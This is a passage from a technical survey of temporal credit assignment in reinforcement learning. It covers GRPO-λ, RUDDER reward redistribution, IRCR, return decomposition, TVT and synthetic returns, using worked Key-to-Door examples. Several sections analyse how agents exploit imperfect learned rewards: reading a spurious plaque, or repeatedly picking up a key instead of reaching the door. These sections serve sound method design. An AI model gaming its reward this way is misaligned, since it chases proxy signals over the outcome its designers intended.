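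Many developers use no critic. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes Monte Carlo updates as the default in most language-model training. GRPO, a common example, samples several answers to the same prompt, compares their scores, and gives every token in an answer the same advantage. This removes the critic's errors, but also any information about which tokens mattered. Some developers still use critics to assign finer credit, including critics that estimate values once per turn, which a later section discusses. Zhang notes that the quality of PPO's token-level baselines is still disputed, and treats a critic's output as a proxy unless researchers have checked it against actual continuations.

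*GRPO-λ* (Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) reintroduces the eligibility trace without a critic. The trace accumulates the log-probabilities of earlier tokens, and GRPO's advantage for the whole answer replaces the temporal-difference error. Across four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 1.2 to 5.8 percentage points higher than with GRPO. A λ of 0.99 worked better than 0.98. A trace that gave extra weight to the earliest tokens as well as the latest sometimes worked better than the classic one. Because GRPO-λ has no learned value function, the divergence that Daley and colleagues demonstrated does not arise in the same form.

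These gains are weak evidence that the trace finds the important tokens, because the substituted error is the same for every token in an answer and the trace can only weight them by position. The trace also made training less stable, so Parthasarathi and colleagues limited negative advantages to −0.1. When they rewarded both correctness and formatting in a model that hadn't been trained on the format, the model could end up optimizing whichever reward was easier. They therefore taught the format first and then rewarded only accuracy.

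## Redistributing the final reward to earlier steps: RUDDER and its successors

Reward redistribution moves the final reward to earlier steps, whereas an eligibility trace leaves it at the end of the episode and carries the resulting error backwards. *RUDDER* (short for "return decomposition for delayed rewards"; Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trains a network to predict an episode's final return at every step, then rewards the agent for each change in the prediction. An action that raises the predicted return is therefore rewarded immediately, even if the real reward arrives much later.

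The RUDDER paper gives the example of a watch repairer who knows a watch's sale price but not what repair and delivery will cost. Records of past deliveries may show which costs come from packing a particular brand and which come from bad weather. The repairer can then add the brand's expected delivery cost to the repair cost immediately. Comparing the average of these sums with the sale price shows whether the brand is worth repairing, without the variation that weather adds to delivery costs.

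### How slowly temporal-difference learning corrects its bias

Arjona-Medina and colleagues use a theorem about temporal-difference learning to justify moving the reward to earlier steps. In one-step learning, the effect of a reward moves back only one step per episode, and the theorem shows that it also shrinks with each step. If all action values start at zero and the only reward, $r$, arrives at the end, the first update to an action $i$ steps before the end is $\alpha^{i+1}r$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. With $\alpha=0.1$ and a reward of 5, the first update to an action ten steps before the end is $5\times10^{-11}$.

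Arjona-Medina and colleagues conclude that the number of updates needed to remove the bias grows exponentially with the delay. Their theorem covers only the first update, and later ones are larger. If the agent took the same path every time, each value would reach half its final level after roughly $(i+1)/\alpha$ episodes, or about 710 for an action 70 steps back with $\alpha = 0.1$. They exclude this case from their exponential claim, which concerns agents whose paths vary through chance or exploration, so that information about the reward has to pass back through many different states.

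Monte Carlo estimates avoid this bias, but the paper shows that a delayed reward can add variance to the estimates of exponentially many states. Both problems come from future rewards, so RUDDER aims to make the expected future reward zero at every step.

### Return-equivalent decision processes

Two decision processes are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. They are strictly return-equivalent if the expected return is also the same for every episode. A reward redistribution divides each episode's return among its steps, so it always produces a strictly return-equivalent process.

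RUDDER's first theorem states that the original and redistributed processes have the same optimal policies. This is because redistribution leaves every policy's expected return unchanged, so the policies with the highest expected return stay the same. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) extends the result to agents that observe only part of the state. The same argument works there because it depends only on total reward.

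The theorem holds even for very poor redistributions. A designer could move the door's 5-point reward to a random step in the apple room, and the best policy would still be to fetch the key and open the door, as long as the reward was given only in episodes where the door was opened. Potential-based shaping is a special case in which the added rewards sum to zero.

The theorem applies to undiscounted returns, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues set $\gamma=1$ throughout. With discounting, moving a reward changes its value. At $\gamma=0.99$, a 5-point reward 70 steps away is worth about 2.5 points, but it is worth the full 5 if it is paid when the agent takes the key. If leaving the key earned 3 points immediately, the redistribution would change the agent's best choice from leaving the key to taking it. Taking the key maximizes the undiscounted total, but leaving it is still optimal in the original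 discounted task.

### Where the reward should go

Let $\hat r_t$ be the redistributed reward at step $t$, and let $\kappa_t$ be the reward that the agent can still expect afterwards:

$$\kappa_t=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k>t}\hat r_k\;\Big|\;s_t,a_t\Big]$$

Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if $\kappa_t=0$ at every step. Their second theorem states that, for a given policy and a reward that originally comes only at the end, this happens exactly when the expected redistributed reward is the difference between consecutive action values of the original task:

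$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1},s_t,a_t]=Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)-Q^\pi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

The two directions of the proof both rest on sums:

- Suppose no future reward remains in expectation after any step. Because the total is unchanged, the rewards paid up to step $t$ must already equal the return expected at that point, which is $Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)$. Subtracting the same statement for step $t-1$ leaves the difference above.
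- Suppose instead that every reward is such a difference. The rewards after step $t$ then telescope to the last action value minus $Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)$. The last action value averages exactly $Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)$ over the ways the episode can continue, so the expected remainder is zero.

The redistributed reward depends on the previous state and action as well as the current ones. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the reward depends only on the current state and action, so an optimal redistribution is generally impossible. The researchers therefore allow rewards to depend on the past while keeping the transitions between states unchanged.

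The third theorem gives the practical benefit. Under an optimal redistribution, the action value in the new process is just the average immediate reward:

$$Q^\pi_{\text{new}}(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}[\hat r_t\mid s_t,a_t]=Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)-\psi^\pi(s_t)$$

The offset $\psi^\pi(s_t)$ is the average action value one step earlier, taken over the ways of reaching $s_t$. It doesn't depend on the action, so every action keeps its original advantage. To estimate values, the agent only has to average the immediate rewards it received for each action in each state, without bootstrapping or summing rewards over many steps.

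### Key-to-Door with redistributed rewards

Take the policy from the first section, which picks up the key with probability 0.1 and then opens the door with probability 0.8, and leave out the apples. The expected return is 0.4 before the agent chooses, 4 once it has the key and 5 when the door opens. A perfect predictor would produce these rewards:

| Episode | Before the choice | At the key | At the door | Total |
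|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the key, opens the door | 0.4 | +3.6 | +1.0 | 5 |
| Takes the key, does not open the door | 0.4 | +3.6 | −4.0 | 0 |
| Leaves the key | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The two numbers in the third column are the true advantages of taking and leaving the key. After the agent takes the key, its expected future reward is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, as the second theorem requires.

Redistribution also reduces the noise in the policy gradient. In the first section, even with a good baseline, the update for taking the key was +4.14 if the door then opened and −0.36 if it didn't. If the agent learns from the immediate redistributed reward, the update is 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24 in both cases. The average over all episodes is still 0.36. With the apples restored, a perfect predictor's forecast would change as the agent collected more or fewer apples than expected. Those changes would become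 rewards in the apple room, and the reward at the key would stay the same.

These rewards are optimal only for the current policy. If the agent learns to take the key 90% of the time, the expected return before the choice rises to 3.6, and taking the key then earns only 0.4. The predictor must therefore keep learning as the agent does.

For tasks that end with a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure, the optimal redistribution gives each action a reward equal to the change in the probability of success.

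### The algorithm

The true action values are unknown, so RUDDER learns them indirectly. Predicting the return of a completed episode is an ordinary regression problem, because the training data contain both the whole sequence of steps and its outcome. The network is an LSTM, a recurrent network with memory cells that can store information over many steps. Training runs as follows:

1. The agent explores. For part of the episode, RUDDER can steer it away from actions with low estimated values, which often lead to states where it gets stuck.
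2. A buffer stores episodes whose returns surprised the LSTM. The LSTM trains more often on those with large prediction errors.
3. The LSTM learns to predict the final return at every step of an episode. Call the prediction after step $t$ $g_t$.
4. Each step receives the difference $h_t=g_t-g_{t-1}$ as its reward, with the prediction before the first step set to zero.
5. After the last step, a correction pays whatever the predictions missed.
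6. The policy learns from the new rewards.

If $R$ is the true return and $g_T$ the final prediction, the correction is

$$c=R-\sum_{t=0}^{T}h_t=R-g_T$$

The differences add up to $g_T$, and adding $c$ makes the total exactly $R$, however bad the predictions were. In the failed episode above, if the network detects the closed door, its prediction drops from 4 to 0, which gives a difference of −4. If it doesn't, its last prediction stays at 4 and the correction is −4. In some experiments, Arjona-Medina and colleagues instead divided the correction equally among all steps, which also preserves the total.

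The researchers considered three ways to measure each step's contribution: differences between predictions, integrated gradients, and layer-wise relevance propagation. The last two trace a finished prediction back through the network to its inputs. Both use information from later in the episode, so the reward for an action can vary with what happened afterwards. This variation adds noise, so the researchers preferred differences between predictions.

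### Explaining away

An accurate predictor can still credit the wrong step. Every state after the key room shows whether the agent holds the key, so a network can predict the return from one of the last states without using the moment the agent picked it up. The prediction then rises only near the end, so the redistributed reward goes to those late steps. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this explaining away, because the later states account for the return and leave no credit for the action that caused it.

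They fix this by giving the network the differences between consecutive state-action pairs instead of the states. The key's status changes only once, at the pick-up, so the change appears in the input only at that step and the network has to store it. Its prediction then changes at the same step.

The argument assumes that the differences are statistically independent, so a later change contains no information about an earlier one. Key-to-Door violates this assumption because the door opening is evidence that the agent picked up the key. Requiring a prediction at every step helps, because the network predicts more accurately before the door opens if it has stored the pick-up. The Atari experiments also added the current frame to the change between frames, so they did not use differences alone.

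Using an LSTM also reduces spurious rewards. A feedforward network makes a separate prediction from each state, each with its own error, and the difference between two errors becomes a reward for an action that had no effect. An LSTM's prediction tends to stay the same until the network stores something new. Its consecutive predictions also share most of their errors, which cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the next.

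### The original experiments

Arjona-Medina and colleagues first tested RUDDER on three small tasks, each designed to expose a weakness of a rival method. They ran 100 trials for each setting and measured how many episodes each method needed to reach 90% of the best expected return.

- **A time bomb.** An agent on a 31 × 31 grid can approach a bomb and defuse it, or run away immediately. Each step away earns a small reward and each step towards the bomb costs a little. At the end, an agent that visited the bomb receives 1,000 points with probability 0.5. Running away immediately earns less on average, but temporal-difference learning needs a long time to discover this.
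- **A choice between two trees.** The agent chooses the left or right branch at the start, and chance determines the rest of the path. Each node on the path adds to a sum that the agent receives at the end. The random later contributions hide the effect of the first choice from Monte Carlo estimates.
- **A costly opening.** Moving up and then right costs 50 points immediately but earns 150 at the end, while any other opening earns 50 once. The later moves are random and don't matter. This task tests how quickly information travels back, including under potential-based shaping.

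RUDDER learned significantly faster than every other method tested on all three tasks. Its lead over Q(λ), which is Q-learning with eligibility traces, grew exponentially with the delay. On the third task it also beat three forms of reward shaping, even though their potentials came from RUDDER's redistribution. Shaping adds rewards but leaves the original 150 points at the end, so the learner still has to connect them to the opening moves.

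These results show that RUDDER solves the problems it was built to solve, but they are weaker evidence of how large its advantage would be on other problems. All the methods with traces used λ = 0.9, so the experiments don't show how much a longer trace would have narrowed the gap.

The researchers then added RUDDER to PPO and compared it with PPO alone on 52 Atari games, using three random seeds and 200 million frames per game. They tuned the baseline's settings and gave it RUDDER's exploration method as well. RUDDER learned faster on 32 games to the baseline's 20, and finished with the higher score on 29 to the baseline's 23. If each game were a coin toss, RUDDER would win at least 29 about a quarter of the time and at least 32 about 6% of the time. The results across all 52 games are therefore weak evidence for a general improvement.

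The difference was much larger on four games that Arjona-Medina and colleagues selected because high scores depend on delayed rewards:

| Game | RUDDER | PPO baseline | Delay in frames | Delayed event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 192 | 56 | 200 | Striking the pins |
| Solaris | 1,827 | 616 | 122 | Navigating the map |
| Venture | 1,350 | 820 | 150 | Finding treasure |
| Seaquest | 4,770 | 1,616 | 272 | Collecting divers |

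The delay runs from the first relevant action to the reward. In Bowling, RUDDER moved reward from the end of the episode to the actions that steered the ball, which is direct evidence that it found sensible steps to credit in that game. The LSTM handled at most 500 frames at a time, and all four delays fit within that limit. The paper warns that LSTMs have trouble with extremely long sequences and that training one may not be worthwhile when rewards aren't delayed.

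RUDDER also can't learn what leads to success until the agent has succeeded at least once. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) reimplements RUDDER with a 16-unit LSTM and starts training it only after the agent has collected more than 256 episodes and seen at least two different returns. If every episode had the same return, a constant prediction would always be correct, and there would be nothing to redistribute.

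### Spreading the return evenly

Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, dropped the predictor altogether. Their method, iterative relative credit refinement (IRCR), gives each action the average return of all past episodes that contained it. With returns rescaled so that the worst so far is 0 and the best is 1, the reward is

$$\hat r(s,a)=\text{average over episodes containing }(s,a)\text{ of }\frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}$$

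Every step in an episode gets equal credit. Averaging over many episodes separates useful actions from useless ones, because useful actions occur more often in episodes with high returns. In versions with neural networks, each stored step gets its episode's rescaled return, and the network that estimates action values averages these returns across episodes.

On a 50 × 50 grid where the only reward came after 150 steps, IRCR learned faster than ordinary Q-learning. The rewards it assigned became sensible along the diagonal from start to goal but remained inaccurate in two corners, where the agent had no need to go. Gangwani and colleagues don't prove that IRCR converges, but they argue that it does by analogy with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly keeps the best of a population of policies.

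IRCR doesn't force an episode's guidance rewards to add up to its true return. The researchers argue that only the relative sizes of the rewards have to be right. Their argument holds if every episode has the same length and each step gets its own episode's rescaled return, because the total is then a fixed multiple of the return plus a constant. It fails when the agent can control the length. In Key-to-Door without apples, an agent that opens the door on entering the third room finishes after 76 steps and collects 76 points of guidance reward. If it opens the door at the last opportunity, it finishes after 85 steps and collects 85. If each step of waiting subtracted 0.02 points, the delay would reduce the true return from 5 to 4.82 but still raise the guidance reward from 76 to about 82.

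### Fitting a reward to every step

Another family of methods trains a model to give each state-action pair a reward $\hat r(s,a)$, so that the rewards of an episode add up to its return. The basic version minimizes the squared error between the sum and the return (*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, 2023). Each training update requires a prediction for every step, which takes a lot of compute in long episodes.

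*Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) reduces the cost by choosing a random set $I$ of $K$ steps from an episode of $n$ steps and scaling up their sum:

$$\text{loss}=\Big(R-\frac{n}{K}\sum_{t\in I}\hat r(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2$$

The scaled sum equals the full sum on average, but the squared error also includes the variance caused by choosing steps at random. The loss therefore penalizes uneven rewards. Consider an episode with two steps and a return of 5, where only the first step mattered. The correct rewards are 5 and 0. With $K=1$, the scaled sum is either 10 or 0, so the loss is 25 whichever step the algorithm chooses. Rewards of 2.5 and 2.5 give a loss of zero. At $K=1$ the method reduces to even spreading, as in IRCR. Larger values of $K$ allow sharper distinctions between steps but require more computation. *Latent Reward* (2024) lists a variant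 that removes the bias.

Neither the basic version nor the randomized one guarantees that the redistributed rewards add up to the episode's actual return. The loss only penalizes mismatches on the training episodes, and neither version corrects the difference when the model misjudges a new episode.

The sub-trajectory method cuts an episode in two at any point and trains a model so that the scores of the two parts add up to the return. It then derives a step's reward from how much the step changes the score of a sub-trajectory. Over a whole episode, these changes add up to the model's score for that episode. This score matches the true return only as closely as the model fits, so an exact match would need a correction.

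### Learning from a few demonstrations

Sometimes an agent hardly ever succeeds by exploring, and people can supply only a few successful episodes, which is too little data for an LSTM. *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2020) replaces the LSTM with multiple sequence alignment, which biologists use to compare related proteins. The algorithm lines up the demonstrations to find events that occur in the same order in all of them, and builds a profile from those events. It then redistributes reward in new episodes according to how they match the profile.

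Align-RUDDER outperformed competing methods on artificial tasks with few demonstrations. In Minecraft, it occasionally mined a diamond, which requires a long series of tools and materials.

An alignment score measures how closely a new episode resembles the demonstrations, so it has no built-in connection to that episode's return. An agent could reproduce the familiar events and still fail at the end. In that case, the redistributed rewards add up to the true return only if a final correction subtracts the excess credit, as in RUDDER.

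### Causal versions

A step can predict the final reward without causing it. If agents that pick up the key also tend to pass a window, a model may raise its predicted reward at the window. Two methods from 2026 try to redistribute reward to the steps that caused it.

*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) builds a graph of explanations, in which each event points to the earlier events that account for it. When a reward arrives, the algorithm follows the graph backwards. It stops when it finds no earlier cause, reaches a maximum depth or has only a negligible amount of reward left to pass on, and assigns the remainder to the event where it stops. This changes the timing of rewards but not their sum, so the undiscounted total equals the true return even if the explanations are wrong. If the learning algorithm then discounts the rewards, moving a reward earlier makes it worth more.

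*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) bases credit on how the outcome would have changed if a baseline policy had chosen some of the actions. It divides the credit using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each participant's contribution over the possible orders in which participants could join. The credits in an episode add up to the actual outcome minus the outcome under the baseline policy, rather than to the true return, but the paper proves that this difference doesn't change the optimal policies.

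A fixed baseline policy lowers every policy's expected total by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. In Key-to-Door, a baseline that earns 0.4 points on average lowers each expected total by 0.4. The paper also allows the current policy to act as its own baseline. Every policy's expected total is then zero, so the totals cannot show which policy is better. The method still works because the baseline outcome comes from freshly sampled actions and is independent of the action the agent took. As with the baselines in the first section, subtracting it leaves the average policy gradient unchanged.

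Some methods for training language models also keep the total reward the same when they redistribute it, and a later section covers them in detail. In *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026), the last turn of a conversation receives the outcome minus the credit already given. *RREDCoT* (2026) divides the reward for a chain of reasoning using weights that must sum to one, and warns that several modifications of GRPO break this rule and so change the optimal policy.

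### Can the agent exploit redistributed rewards?

Suppose successful agents often read a plaque on the way to the door, and the LSTM has learned to raise its prediction by 3 points when the agent reads it. The plaque has no effect on the door. An agent that reads it without having the key receives 3 points, but the correction later takes them back, so the total is still zero. The agent can't raise its total without raising the true return, however inaccurate the LSTM is.

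Without the correction, the agent keeps the 3 points and has a reason to read the plaque for its own sake. It is then maximizing the output of a regression model. In the reimplementation in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, for example, the step rewards add up to a scaled version of the LSTM's prediction. The paper describes this as approximately equal to the true return, but the approximation is good only where the LSTM is accurate.

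How much an agent can exploit the model depends on the model's form. If the rewards are differences between successive predictions of the return, their sum can't exceed the highest return the agent can get the model to predict. A model that gives each state-action pair its own reward has no such limit, because the agent may be able to repeat a highly rewarded action until the episode ends.

*Exploiting the Flexibility of LLM Inference for Frequency Regulation Service* (2026), which applies redistribution to a problem in power-grid management, derives a bound on the error. It divides an episode into segments, where segment $b$ starts at step $t_b$. If $\varepsilon_b$ is the difference between the discounted redistributed reward and the true return in that segment, then

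$$\big|V^\pi_{\text{orig}}(s)-V^\pi_{\text{redis}}(s)\big|\le\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_b\gamma^{t_b-1}|\varepsilon_b|\Big]$$

If the right-hand side were at most 0.5 for every policy, the best policy under the redistributed reward would be at most 1 point short of the true optimum. But the average is taken over each policy's own episodes, so a small error on past episodes doesn't guarantee a small error for a policy that has learned to exploit the model's errors. The paper assumes that the error shrinks as training continues and derives the consequences.

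Even a correct total protects the agent only if the agent learns from the whole total. Some versions of RUDDER use the immediate redistributed reward as the action value, as the third theorem allows when the redistribution is optimal. The correction arrives after the last action, so it never enters the immediate reward for reading the plaque. These versions therefore credit reading the plaque with the full 3 points until the LSTM improves. Dividing the correction equally among the steps hardly helps, because in a 76-step episode it subtracts only 0.04 points from the reward for reading the plaque.

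Arjona-Medina and colleagues provide alternatives for when the redistribution is imperfect. One estimates the remaining future reward $\kappa$ and adds it to the immediate reward. Another applies Q-learning to the redistributed rewards, which accounts for later rewards, including the correction. In the Atari experiments, PPO used a value function for the redistributed rewards. These versions bring back some of the bootstrapping that RUDDER was meant to eliminate, but they don't depend on perfect predictions.

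The researchers themselves warn that redistribution "may introduce disturbing spurious reward signals". Continued training counteracts these signals, because the LSTM always learns from true returns and trains most often on the episodes it predicted worst, such as one in which the agent reads the plaque and then fails.

That remedy depends on the agent continuing to visit the relevant states. The first theorem identifies the best policy but doesn't guarantee that learning will find it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues note that proofs of convergence to an optimal policy are difficult, because training can settle at a stable point that isn't optimal. For instance, if early failures lead the LSTM to predict a lower return whenever the agent takes the key, a learner that relies on immediate rewards will stop taking it. The buffer then receives no new episodes that could correct the prediction.

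## Learning which states predict distant reward: synthetic returns

RUDDER predicts the return of a whole episode and rewards the steps where the prediction changes. Other methods look for pairs of an early state and a later reward that depends on it, so credit can pass directly from the reward to the state, however much happens in between. Temporal Value Transport (TVT), by Hung and colleagues, finds these pairs by tracking what the agent recalls, and sends value back to the remembered moments. The synthetic returns method of Raposo and colleagues finds them by regression and rewards the agent for entering the early state.

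### Sending value back through memory

A TVT agent stores a compressed description of every step in a memory. At each later step, it searches the memory and gives every stored step an attention weight. The weights of one search add up to 1. The agent learns to search well because memories help it predict value. At the door, for example, a memory of the key room tells it whether 5 points are coming. TVT then reuses the attention weights to assign credit:

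1. It looks for moments when the read strength, a number that controls how sharply the search focuses, rises above a threshold. It picks the strongest moment $t'$ in each such period.
2. It takes the agent's value estimate for the step after $t'$.
3. It adds a share of that estimate to the reward of each earlier step $t$, in proportion to the attention weight $w_{t'}[t]$:

$$r_t\leftarrow r_t+\alpha\,w_{t'}[t]\,\hat V(s_{t'+1})$$

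TVT leaves out the most recent $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which ordinary learning can handle. At $\gamma=0.96$, that is 25 steps. If the value estimate is 5, $\alpha$ is 0.9 and the agent gives 90% of its attention to the moment it picked up the key, TVT adds about 4 points of reward to that moment.

In Key-to-Door, this made the variance of the learning target in the key room almost a hundred times smaller than that of the undiscounted return. Hung and colleagues also tested a chain of dependencies in which the agent had to fetch a key, use it much later to open a door and see a coloured square, and later still choose the matching square. TVT solved the task by sending value from the last phase to the door and from there to the key. The other agents did no better than chance in the last phase and did not try to get the key.

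Raposo and colleagues point out two limitations of TVT. It doesn't model which state explains which part of a reward, so it transports the whole value estimate, including any part unrelated to the remembered state. It also needs the early state and the recall to fall within the same unroll, the stretch of experience the agent uses for one update, and very long episodes don't fit into one unroll.

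### The regression

Synthetic returns replaces recall with a model of the current reward. For every step $t$, the model combines a prediction from the current state with a sum of contributions from all earlier states in the episode:

$$\text{predicted reward at } t \;=\; b(s_t)+g(s_t)\sum_{k<t}c(s_k)$$

Training minimizes the squared difference between this prediction and the actual reward $r_t$. The model's three parts are small neural networks that train together:

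- The baseline $b(s_t)$ predicts the part of the reward that the current state explains. For an agent standing on an apple, it should be 1.
- The contribution $c(s_k)$ is a number for each earlier state. For picking up the key, it should be large.
- The gate $g(s_t)$, between 0 and 1, determines whether earlier states matter at this step. It should be near 0 in the apple room and near 1 at the door.

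Suppose the door jams in one attempt out of five, so trying it earns 4 points on average with the key and nothing without it. If the gate is fully open at the door and the baseline there is 0, the best fit is $c=4$ for picking up the key. Rewards from the apples don't affect this estimate, because the regression predicts each step's reward separately rather than the total.

The contribution depends only on the earlier state. Once the model has learned it, the agent can compute it on entering a state, without knowing what will happen later. Raposo and colleagues call this number the synthetic return and train the agent on

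$$\tilde r_t=\alpha\,c(s_t)+\beta\,r_t$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed weights. An ordinary temporal-difference learner maximizes the new reward, handling short delays through $r_t$ and long ones through $c(s_t)$.

### What the gate assumes

The separate gate and contribution work only if each state affects the reward at a single future state. Suppose the key opens three identical doors worth 5 points each. Setting $c=5$ for the key and opening the gate at each door predicts every reward correctly, but the key is worth 15 points in total. An agent choosing between this key and an object worth 8 points would wrongly pick the object. The researchers acknowledge this limitation when they say the method is insensitive to how often a predicted state occurs.

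The size of $c$ is also uncertain, because the regression constrains only the product of gate and contribution. A half-open gate with $c=8$ predicts the same 4 points at the jamming door as an open gate with $c=4$, but gives the agent twice as much reward for the key. The researchers therefore do not guarantee what $c$ will converge to, although the values they inspected were sensible.

They also describe a fuller version in which the contribution depends on both the earlier and the later state. A second network learns to predict the sum of a state's contributions over the rest of the episode, so three doors would count three times. They didn't test it, because it requires extra processing at the end of each episode, which common training systems don't support.

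### The original experiments

Raposo and colleagues added synthetic returns to IMPALA and compared the result with IMPALA alone. Except in Skiing, they kept the true reward at full weight ($\beta=1$) and searched for $\alpha$ between 0.01 and 0.5.

The simplest test was a chain of 17 states. The agent starts in the middle and moves left or right for ten steps, then receives 1 point if it visited a trigger state seven places to the right of its start. A random policy gets there in about 2% of episodes. (The paper gives 0.8%, which is the chance of seven moves to the right in a row.) The researchers set the discount factor to zero at the final transition, so no value could pass back across it and IMPALA could not learn the task. With synthetic returns it learned reliably, and $c$ was high at the trigger state and close to zero elsewhere.

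In Catch, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling balls on a 7 × 7 grid. In the delayed version, each episode has 20 balls, and the agent receives the reward for all its catches at the end. The agent with synthetic returns caught all 20 after 60 million steps, while IMPALA alone averaged 13 after 200 million. IMPALA alone could in principle learn this task, so the comparison is better evidence of the practical benefit than the chain task is. IMPALA alone also did worse as the number of balls increased, while the agent with synthetic returns was hardly affected.

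Synthetic returns solved Key-to-Door, where IMPALA had failed to take the key consistently. The value of $c$ rose sharply when the agent picked up the key and stayed near zero in the other rooms. The method also worked when opening the door earned no reward and instead ended a penalty of 1 point per step. The key still had a positive contribution, because $c$ measures how much a later reward exceeds the baseline's prediction.

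On the Atari game Pong, which needs no long-term credit assignment, the two agents performed identically.

### Skiing without the true reward

The Atari game Skiing was the hardest test. As *Agent57* (2020) explains, the player skis downhill through a series of gates, each missed gate adds a five-second penalty, and the reward comes only at the end. According to Raposo and colleagues, that paper's agent, also called Agent57, was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to reach human performance on the game. Its best run needed 43.5 billion steps to reach that level, while IMPALA with synthetic returns needed under 1.5 billion.

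The researchers changed two things for this game. They first trained the baseline to predict as much of the reward as possible, then fitted the contributions to what was left. They also set $\beta=0$, which worked best, so the agent trained only on synthetic returns. The game's own reward affected the agent only through the regression.

The reported curves are the best four of 40 runs with randomly chosen settings. Results varied a lot between runs, even within narrow ranges of settings. Forty full runs of 1.5 billion steps would have taken 60 billion steps, more than Agent57's best run, although the researchers used fewer because they stopped weak runs early. The results show that an agent can learn a skill from synthetic returns alone, but not that it will do so reliably. We can't tell from the game scores whether the agents in the weak runs had a poor model of the reward or exploited it.

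### What happens when the agent re-enters a valuable state

Over an episode with return $R$ (taking $\gamma=1$), the agent's training rewards add up to

$$\alpha\sum_t c(s_t)+\beta R$$

Nothing constrains the first term to match the true return. RUDDER's final correction removes credit that the outcome didn't justify, but the synthetic returns method has no such step. The agent can raise this total without raising $R$ if it can visit states with a high $c$ more often.

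The following example is a derivation from the equations, not a reported result. Change Key-to-Door so that the agent can put the key down and pick it up again, which takes two steps. Leave out the apples, keep the jamming door, and let $c=4$ for picking up the key and 0 for everything else. The agent first reaches the key at step 3. In the last row, it can also stay in the key room for 100 steps and miss the door. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, the average totals are:

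| Behaviour | Synthetic returns | True return | Training total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the key | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks it up once, tries the door | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Picks it up 7 times in 15 steps, tries the door | 28 | 4 | 32 |
| Picks it up 49 times in 100 steps, misses the door | 196 | 0 | 196 |

The agent earns another 4 points each time it returns to the key, just as the bicycle agent earned new reward on every lap. This repetition is harmless as long as the agent has to leave after 15 steps, because it still reaches the door. Once the agent can stay, it maximizes the training reward by never going to the door.

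A small $\alpha$ doesn't necessarily prevent this. At $\alpha=0.1$, the behavior in the last row still earns 19.6 points, against 4.4 for picking up the key once and trying the door. Discounting makes the problem worse. At $\gamma=0.9$, the discount factor that the agent with synthetic returns used in Catch, a door 70 steps away adds 0.0025 points to the value of picking up the key, while a second pick-up two steps later adds 0.32.

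Raposo and colleagues discuss a related problem, double counting: if a state earns a synthetic return shortly before the real reward arrives, temporal-difference learning credits the state for the same reward again. They found that this caused no trouble in practice, because a low discount factor removes most of the second credit when delays are long. But it also leaves the synthetic return as almost the only incentive to fetch the key, so an error in the synthetic return matters more.

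Their tasks offered few chances to exploit re-entry. In Catch, for example, each ball falls only once. The chain task did allow a small exploit. An agent that reaches the trigger state on step 7 can step away and return on step 9, collecting the synthetic return twice. It would still receive the full reward of 1 point, so the extra visit wouldn't show in its score.

### What refitting can repair

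The regression keeps training on real rewards while the policy changes, so its training data may eventually include the repeated pick-ups. Whether this corrects $c$ depends on what the new episodes contain and what the model can distinguish.

Suppose the agent always tries the door, and equal numbers of episodes contain no pick-up, one pick-up and seven. The average rewards at the door are 0, 4 and 4. If the model can only use the number of pick-ups to tell these episodes apart, the best fit has a baseline of 1.67 at the door and $c=0.37$. Refitting has reduced the synthetic reward for each pick-up from 4 points to 0.37, but the agent still gets seven times as much for seven pick-ups as for one, because the model adds the same amount for each pick-up and can't capture the fact that one key is enough.

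The fit improves if the model can recognize the moment when the agent puts the key down and give that state a contribution of −4. One pick-up then adds 4, and seven pick-ups with six put-downs also add 28 − 24 = 4, so the predictions are exact and repeating the loop earns nothing. A state description that records whether the agent has held the key before would also work, because only the first pick-up would need a positive contribution. In the published experiments, however, each state's description came only from the observation at that step, so a repeated pick-up that looked like the first would get the same $c$.

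Refitting can't be relied on to correct $c$ if the agent stops going to the door. The true reward in the key room is always zero, and the model predicts zero whenever the gate is closed, whatever the value of $c$. If the gate is slightly open, the model can reduce its error by closing the gate further instead of lowering $c$, so data from the key room alone doesn't force $c$ down.

Too little variety causes a milder version of this problem. If the agent takes the key in every episode, the baseline alone can predict the average reward at the door, and the regression can no longer isolate the key's contribution.

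### Which state gets the credit

Suppose every agent that takes the key also walks past a window, and no other agent does. Any two contributions that sum to 4 then fit the data perfectly, such as 4 for the key and 0 for the window, 0 and 4, 2 and 2, or 10 and −6. Raposo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression does not determine which pair is correct.

If the regression credits the window, the agent may learn to walk past it without taking the key. When that agent later fails at the door, the regression gets an episode in which the agent passed the window but did not take the key, and it can shift the credit to the key. This correction again requires the agent to keep trying the door.

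The paper proposes fitting the states in order as a possible remedy. The first state would explain as much of the reward as possible, and each later state would explain what remained. This would decide which state gets the credit, but by order rather than cause, so if the window came before the key, the window would receive all the credit. A later section covers methods for estimating whether an action made a difference.

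### Independent tests

Zheng, Vuorio and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment*, ran TVT's published code on nine versions of Key-to-Door with different apple rewards. TVT did not learn to fetch the key quickly. They left out synthetic returns because no source code was available.

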